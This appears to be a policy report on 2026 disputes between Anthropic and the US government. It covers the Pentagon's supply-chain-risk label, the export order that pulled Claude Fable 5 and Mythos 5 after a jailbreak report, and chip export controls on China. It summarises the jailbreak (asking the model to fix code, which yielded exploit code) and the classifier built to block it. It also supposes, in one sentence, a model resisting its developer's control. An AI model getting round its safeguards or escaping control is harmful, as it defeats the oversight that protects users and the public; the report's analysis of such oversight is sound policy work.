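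Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by early December, so the designation under the 2018 Act remained in force.

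### Agencies that relied on Claude

Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post within days. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and the health department soon began removing it. The agency that maintains US nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. More than a hundred corporate customers also contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

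The armed forces moved more slowly because they depended on Claude more. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A week earlier, Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) had described Claude as the only AI model on a number of classified systems. An analyst said removing it would be "painful", according to Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

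By 20 November, Michael had told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This complaint is broader than the one in the court record. Anthropic's general policy does prohibit weapons design, but only the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare remained in dispute in its negotiations with the department.

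Other officials wanted to work more with the company. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. The June export order against the company arose from a separate dispute.

Anthropic went public on 19 November, valued at nearly $2 trillion, so the designation did not ruin it. But Lin's injunction had suspended the broadest measures after a month, and Anthropic had estimated that the full set would cost it billions in revenue in 2026 alone. A smaller developer, or one that lost in both courts, might not be able to afford the same refusal.

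### What other developers accepted

Hegseth's January memorandum makes "any lawful use" a standard term, so a developer that wants a new military contract is under pressure to accept the principle Anthropic rejected. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo from Amodei to his staff, the deal included a "safety layer", which he called "safety theater". Amodei ran a competitor that had just lost the customer, so his verdict is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's arrangement works.

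If the layer is a technical filter, it can block requests that the developer never sees, which gives it an advantage over Anthropic's contract. The filter's value would depend on whether the department could have it changed or switched off.

### Usage policies once a military depends on a model

Anthropic's limits applied for about two years without any recorded complaint from the department. That does not show that the military kept to them, because the company had no way to check. Anthropic was cleared of the sabotage charge because it could not see how the military used the model or turn the model off, but this also made its policy hard to enforce. A developer in that position can enforce a usage policy only by going to court or refusing the next contract.

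The department's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some leverage until other suppliers could take over, but it also gave the department a stronger reason to remove the limits. Anthropic's refusal may have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the department could still pursue either with another developer's model. If that model is less reliable, the refusal could even make an accident more likely.

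A developer could instead train a model to refuse certain tasks, which would work even on a classified network but carries a legal risk after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The majority counted both Claude's past refusals and Anthropic's influence over its training as evidence of danger, and every developer has that influence over its own models. A future secretary could use the same reasoning against any company whose safety training he distrusts. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would also discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

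A law would apply whichever company wins the contract. The department's rules on autonomous weapons are its own policy. Congress requires it to report any change to them within 30 days and, through 2029, to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, but neither requirement limits which weapons it may use. Congress has set no rules for how the department uses AI models or how reliable they must be. Senator Elissa Slotkin blamed the dispute on this lack of limits, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). MeriTalk reports that her AI Guardrails Act would ban AI for mass surveillance and for authorising nuclear launches, and would require explicit human authorisation for lethal drone strikes. Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand have introduced related bills. If Congress passed such a law, a contract for "all lawful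 uses" would exclude the banned uses.

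## Can a government order a frontier model off the market?

On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. Anthropic was still in court over its refusal to lift limits on military use, but this order concerned a commercial release and relied on export control law. The department had long used that law to restrict AI chips, but never to decide who could use a model.

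### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the administration learned of their report and that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Dario Amodei asked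 for more time and information. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg saw. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick did not order a shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable. But the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company cut off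 everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### When does access count as an export?

US export rules treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

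Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Commerce cited. The first lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, which is an odd basis for cutting off civilian users in Canada.

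A deeper problem is that someone who uses a model over the internet may not receive any technology, since they get only answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

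The government could reply that access to a frontier model eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the frontier model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes recover the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) offers the government a better argument, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but the letter covered both models in full, including harmless uses such as help with recipes.

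Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, but Harvard Law Review thought the theory of access was a considerable stretch. Harvard Law Review's view looks stronger under the published rules. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, citing its latest evaluation of the risks, without conceding anything about its authority.

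### The dispute over the safeguards

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account on social media. He said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Rozenshtein quotes him saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that another official told Politico the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, fear that China could gain access to Mythos.

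Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. Two weeks later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit one flaw, but said that every other model the company tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

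Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. The tests also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they do not show whether the same request would have exposed more serious flaws in other code. Still, the government has published no competing evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can have a serious gap, but if CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why an emergency order was needed.

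Some observers suspected that a grudge from the military dispute was behind the order. Sacks denied any connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Pete Hegseth made that denial less convincing by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

### Approved partners first, then everyone

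Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This would make sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted any filter.

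On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The withdrawal was conditional, according to a letter that Reuters saw (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed.

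Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and compute for testing. Early access was still formally voluntary under Trump's June executive order, but Anthropic was now offering it under a threat.

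### Did other developers face the same limits?

The government put milder pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". There is no sign that OpenAI received a letter like Anthropic's.

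Even so, the letter probably made the request harder for other developers to refuse, because they had seen a competitor lose its best product in an evening. When a congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

No similar order against another developer is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since Commerce does not publish these letters. The export rule of November 2026 put new controls on chips and data centres, so it did not turn the June order into a general policy. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the November rule also formally rescinded a January 2025 rule that had controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. Anthropic has meanwhile put a successor, Fable 5.2, on general sale.

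### A working brake without published rules

Many people who worry about catastrophic AI have wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous deployment. Amodei himself had argued that month that government should have the power to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. The June order shows that the United States can already block one, at least when the company obeys. It also shows why a voluntary scheme may not be enough, since officials spent hours making requests without success, while a letter carrying penalties worked in less than five hours.

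Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes AI risk very seriously, accepts that much in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked, even though he concludes there was no real jailbreak. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, another supporter of AI oversight denies that the shutdown improved safety at all and asks who may order one, and on what evidence.

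The letter did not name a capability that would trigger an order or a test that Anthropic could pass to have it lifted. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, but no independent body was available to check the facts. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. Some people would welcome a halt to new releases, but in practice a standard that every company fails lets officials choose which one to punish.

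This arbitrariness can damage safety as well as fairness. The order followed a report from researchers looking for weaknesses, which is useful work. If a modest finding can lead the government to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, companies have a reason to discourage outsiders from looking and to tell officials less. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, written from a free-market position, quotes a security researcher who called the order an "own goal" because it took a useful tool from defenders.

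This kind of order also has limits. It worked because Anthropic runs its models on servers it can control, but it would not stop people from running weights that a thief had copied or a developer had published. It also did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using Mythos inside the company. If a model resisted its developer's control, an order that restricted only foreigners would leave it running.

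### Dependence abroad

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff lost access along with everyone else. On 26 June, American organisations began to regain access to Mythos, while Anthropic was still working to restore access for its international partners.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two University of Surrey academics, is the most developed British response. It argues that access to the most capable models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. Businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski expect Britain's exposure to grow as cyber defence comes to rely on frontier models, but they do not claim that the country became defenceless overnight,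 since most break-ins still exploit basic security failings.

*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) had described this position a year earlier. Leicht expected that if Washington and Beijing came to see AI mainly as a weapon, they would share it only with a trusted circle, and other countries would have to earn a place by being useful and guarding against leaks. Lutnick's approved list was a small example of this.

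Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. In India, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) drew the same conclusion. The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees about the motive, arguing in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a cyber risk, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. He is probably right, since Americans lost the models too. But a hospital in Lyon that uses American models depends on them whatever the motive was.

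Few countries could build a domestic replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power. They suggest that other states negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so nobody can later switch off a copy that a state runs on its own machines.

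That reserve is useful but weaker than the best closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. On a simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. On a harder test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so paying customers would see a smaller gap.

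The same figures bear on what an American order can achieve. If a freely available Chinese model is some way behind, withdrawing an American one delays attackers for a while and leads foreign customers to consider the Chinese one. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that buyers who fear losing a product will switch to an inferior one or develop their own. The administration wants the world to depend on American AI, but its action in June gave other countries a strong reason to avoid that dependence.

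### What an emergency power would need

The government's power over frontier models would be sounder if it rested on a law about deployment instead of exports. Congress could let an agency suspend a model for all users, or restrict its use inside the company, without having to justify each order by a foreign threat. Such a law would also settle the doubt about remote access, which a developer more defiant than Anthropic could exploit in court when the government most needs to act.

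The law would need a testable threshold. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score very low on the first. A request as plain as "fix this code" might score high on the last two. A regulator would therefore have to decide in advance how to weigh the scores, and it should not leave that decision to Anthropic, Amazon and the other companies drafting the scale. Dangers other than jailbreaks would need their own tests.

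A hearing before the order would be fairer, but it could give attackers a week with a dangerous model. One solution is to let officials act first, but have the order lapse within days unless they show their evidence to an independent reviewer, in secret if necessary. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, applied "until further notice". The developer should see the technical evidence at once, since it has to fix the problem.

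On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions that would serve as a checklist for the rest (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether other models had the same capability, what would lead the department to lift the order, and who would decide. The question about other models matters most for preventing abuse, because an agency that must run the same test on every comparable model will find it much harder to single out a company the president dislikes.

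Developers would also need to verify important customers in advance. Anthropic shut out American hospitals and British officials because it could not tell its users apart. With verification in place, an order could cut off the general public while leaving defenders connected, including those in allied countries with a negotiated guarantee.

The Commerce Department could take a first step without Congress. Mayer Brown points out that the department could identify the capabilities that concern it and publish a control with technical thresholds, using an existing category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance what might trigger an order, but a court could still decide that using a model is not an export.

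## Do export controls on chips buy time for safety?

The US Commerce Department has openly used export law to restrict frontier models once, for 18 days. It has used the same law to restrict China's access to AI chips since 2022. Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe support the chip controls because they expect China to be held back, which would let American developers slow down when a model looked dangerous without losing their lead.

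### How the controls work

Very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell these machines to China, so Chinese manufacturers use older ones, which take more steps and spoil more chips. Nearly all advanced chip production relies on American software and tools, so the United States claims authority over chips made in Taiwan too.

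The rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A seller needs a licence to send China a chip above the main TPP threshold of 4,800, and officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

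Suppose the leading developers triple their compute every year. A rival that can get only a third as much is then a year behind, and one that can get a ninth is two years behind. The real delay should be shorter, because engineers keep finding ways to train models with less compute, and a follower can learn from published research or from the leader's models. Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run, so controls might restrict China's use of a model even after Chinese developers had caught up.

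### Four years of changing rules

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* dates the controls to October 2022, when the Biden administration announced broad limits on chip exports to China. Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits, so the government tightened them a year later. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but fast memory that makes it good at running trained models. In January 2025, Biden's AI Diffusion Rule extended the licensing requirements worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

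Trump's policy on direct chip sales to China has changed several times. His administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, agreed to resume them in July, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December it also allowed sales of the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 and more than six times as fast as the H20 by TPP.

Under the January 2026 rule for such chips, Nvidia may ship to China at most half as many as it sells to American customers for use in the United States. The sales must not reduce supply to American buyers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). H200s that enter the United States on their way to China also face a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said sales on these terms would strengthen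 American technology.

### The rules in December 2026

For more than a year after Trump dropped Biden's worldwide rule on chip exports, companies in Singapore and several other countries could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main requirements are now as follows.

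| Transaction | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sending advanced chips to China | Licence, with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips |
| Selling them abroad to a company with its headquarters in China | Licence |
| Sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, except for American-owned companies whose suppliers report the sale |
| Sending them to the United Arab Emirates | Licence, unless only preapproved entities are involved |
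| Supplying a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Licence |

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds linked sites together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several of them. The limit also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers.

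Officials can still license the rentals, and the rule exempts shopping and social media recommendation systems. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the main effect is still to come. The rule may also be open to legal challenge, because it departs from the department's earlier advice on cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law to cover remote access.

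Congress may soon go further. By 3 December, its negotiators had approved adding three chip bills to the annual defence act, though none was yet law, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would require checks against smuggling. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

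### How much computing power reaches China?

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing data that a House committee released. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

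Far fewer chips arrived. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion spread over that many chips would be $4,000 each, and an H200 costs many times that.

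Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Nobody has a good count of smuggled chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that chips have also reached universities on the US trade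 blacklist.

Renting chips may matter more than smuggling them as a way around export controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* describes internal documents from 2024 and 2025 that record $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, some involving a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. They do not show who ended up using the computing power, or that any of the hardware entered China.

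Hindustan Times' *Cases against Megaspeed, the Singapore firm tied to Jensen Huang’s brief ouster* reports that until November, Megaspeed could generally install Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Indonesia and legally rent them to Alibaba, but needed a US licence to move them into China. Trade records show large gaps between the chips it imported and those Nvidia found in its data centres, and the Justice Department is investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia says it stopped supplying the company in June 2025, but Stanciuc's (2026) *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* reports large later imports. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November.

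China's own production is harder to measure. In June 2025, Kessler estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The estimate is now old and came from an official with an interest in showing that the controls worked. By August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described domestic chips as dominating the Chinese market. But that market is closed to most foreign chips, so domestic chips could dominate it even if China doesn't make enough of them.

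Together, the figures suggest that the controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without cutting them off from American chips. The figures don't show how large either effect is.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its index combines results from many tests of general ability but covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss an unreleased system in either country.

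The gap looks different on other measures. The chatbot votes from early 2025 showed almost no gap, but they reflect only which answers people prefer. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed a wide gap, but only in cyberattacks. A Chinese model can therefore be nearly as good at conversation but well behind at long, difficult tasks.

None of these measures shows how much of the gap comes from export controls, because American companies also have more money and started earlier. But the gap might have been wider if the controls had worked better. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs in Chinese models of Blackwell chips, which the United States has never agreed to sell to China.

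### How China has responded

China has restricted purchases of American chips even when the US allowed the sales. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20. In August 2026 it began to admit H200s case by case, but most of the chips each company could buy under its US licence had to stay outside the mainland, according to James. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Refusing foreign chips leaves Chinese developers with less compute now, but it gives domestic chipmakers customers and experience.

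China also controls materials that other countries need. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, apparently in retaliation for Biden's latest chip restrictions. These materials are used in semiconductors and military equipment. China added controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and broadened them that October. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. According to the article, these controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

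After Trump and Xi agreed a truce in late 2025, China suspended the ban and its newest rare earth controls. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. General licensing requirements and a ban on exports to the US military remain in place (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The suspension of the newest rare earth controls ends on 10 January. American chip controls therefore depend on Washington's willingness to risk losing these supplies.

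### Would a longer lead go to safety?

The safety argument for the controls needs every one of these claims to be true:

1. China needs large amounts of compute to match the American frontier.
2. The controls reduce the compute it can get.
3. China therefore reaches each level of capability later than it would have.
4. American developers, or their government, use the extra lead to slow down at dangerous points.
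5. Researchers use the added time to make the systems safer.

Suppose an American developer could build a dangerous system in month 12 and a Chinese developer could build one in month 19. The American developer could spend seven months on safety work before the Chinese developer caught up. If export controls delayed the Chinese system to month 24, the American developer would have 12 months. But if it released its system in month 12 anyway, the controls would only delay the second system, without giving anyone more time to make the first one safe.

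The claim that the leader would slow down is the weakest. Developers sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but OpenAI soon announced its own cyber model. A lead over China does not protect an American company from its American competitors. A company that paused for seven months could lose its customers to a domestic rival, however few chips China had.

The government could solve this problem by slowing every American developer at once, but it has mostly treated the lead as something to protect. Trump's June order gave government testers less time, apparently for this reason. The November rule was not a safety measure either. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to protect national security while promoting American technology abroad, and did not mention using the lead to slow down.

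The controls might even speed up frontier AI development, because chips that China doesn't buy go to other customers, many of them American. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, but Kress expected no loss in total sales because so many other buyers were waiting. If the extra chips let the American developer finish in month 10 instead of month 12, its lead grows by two months, but there are two fewer months for safety research. For the controls to help, the developer would have to wait at least two months before going further.

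Even without a slowdown, delaying China could have some value for safety. Defenders would have longer to fix software flaws before a second state had the same cyber tools. Fewer countries would be close to building a dangerous system, so an agreement might need fewer members. These benefits are real but smaller than supporters hope. They would be much larger if Congress tied a rule for American developers to the size of the lead, for example by requiring a longer test period whenever the lead was wide.

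### Do controls deepen mistrust or speed up Chinese chipmaking?

China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said the remote-access rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the first US-China talks on AI safety, which had not yet taken place.

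Supporters of the controls can point out that Trump and Xi still reached an understanding on human involvement in military operations three days after the announcement, and that China then extended its minerals pause, which suggests that talks can survive the controls. But Beijing's restraint may have had more to do with Trump than with the controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China regards him as its best chance of stopping further restrictions. If China gave up on him, it would have less reason to hold back. The mistrust could also do more harm later, when each side has to believe that a proposed limit on AI is meant to prevent a disaster and not to keep it permanently behind.

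Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers. He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but he is probably right that the controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to support local suppliers. His remedy, selling China more American chips, looks weaker after 2026, because China did not become willing to depend on them when Washington allowed H200 sales. Beijing kept most of the H200s out.

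Controls on chipmaking tools are less open to this objection, because they make it harder to produce the Chinese chips that a chip ban creates demand for. The Match Act would tighten these tool controls, but at a cost to allies. The Dutch toolmaker ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and if the Dutch government resents the pressure, it may enforce the rules less willingly. China may also build the tools itself over a decade or more, so the controls are more useful if AI becomes dangerous soon.

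### Checking where a chip is

The gaps in Megaspeed's chip count show how little a seller knows about its chips after delivery. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, using inspections, statements from the buyer or signals from the chip. An industry association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

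A signal-based location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer without stealing its key or breaking into the server. A slow connection can also delay an honest owner's reply, so a failed check is a reason to inspect but does not prove smuggling.

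Location checks do not show who is using a chip or for what. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, the chips would pass every check, so the government would still have to rely on data centres to identify their customers.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the bill's text. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a first requirement and let it choose among several methods. One is "periodic" inspections, which Rehman considers too weak because an owner who knows the date can move chips before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason.

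The same checks could later help states verify an agreement to limit AI. If each country declared its large data centres, missing chips would suggest that one of them had built another in secret. The checks would work only on chips with the feature, and China makes more and more of its own chips. Beijing would also have to accept the checks. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door. Beijing would be more likely to accept a system that both governments helped design, with servers outside American control, than one that Washington built to catch Chinese smugglers.

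## Will governments take over AI companies?

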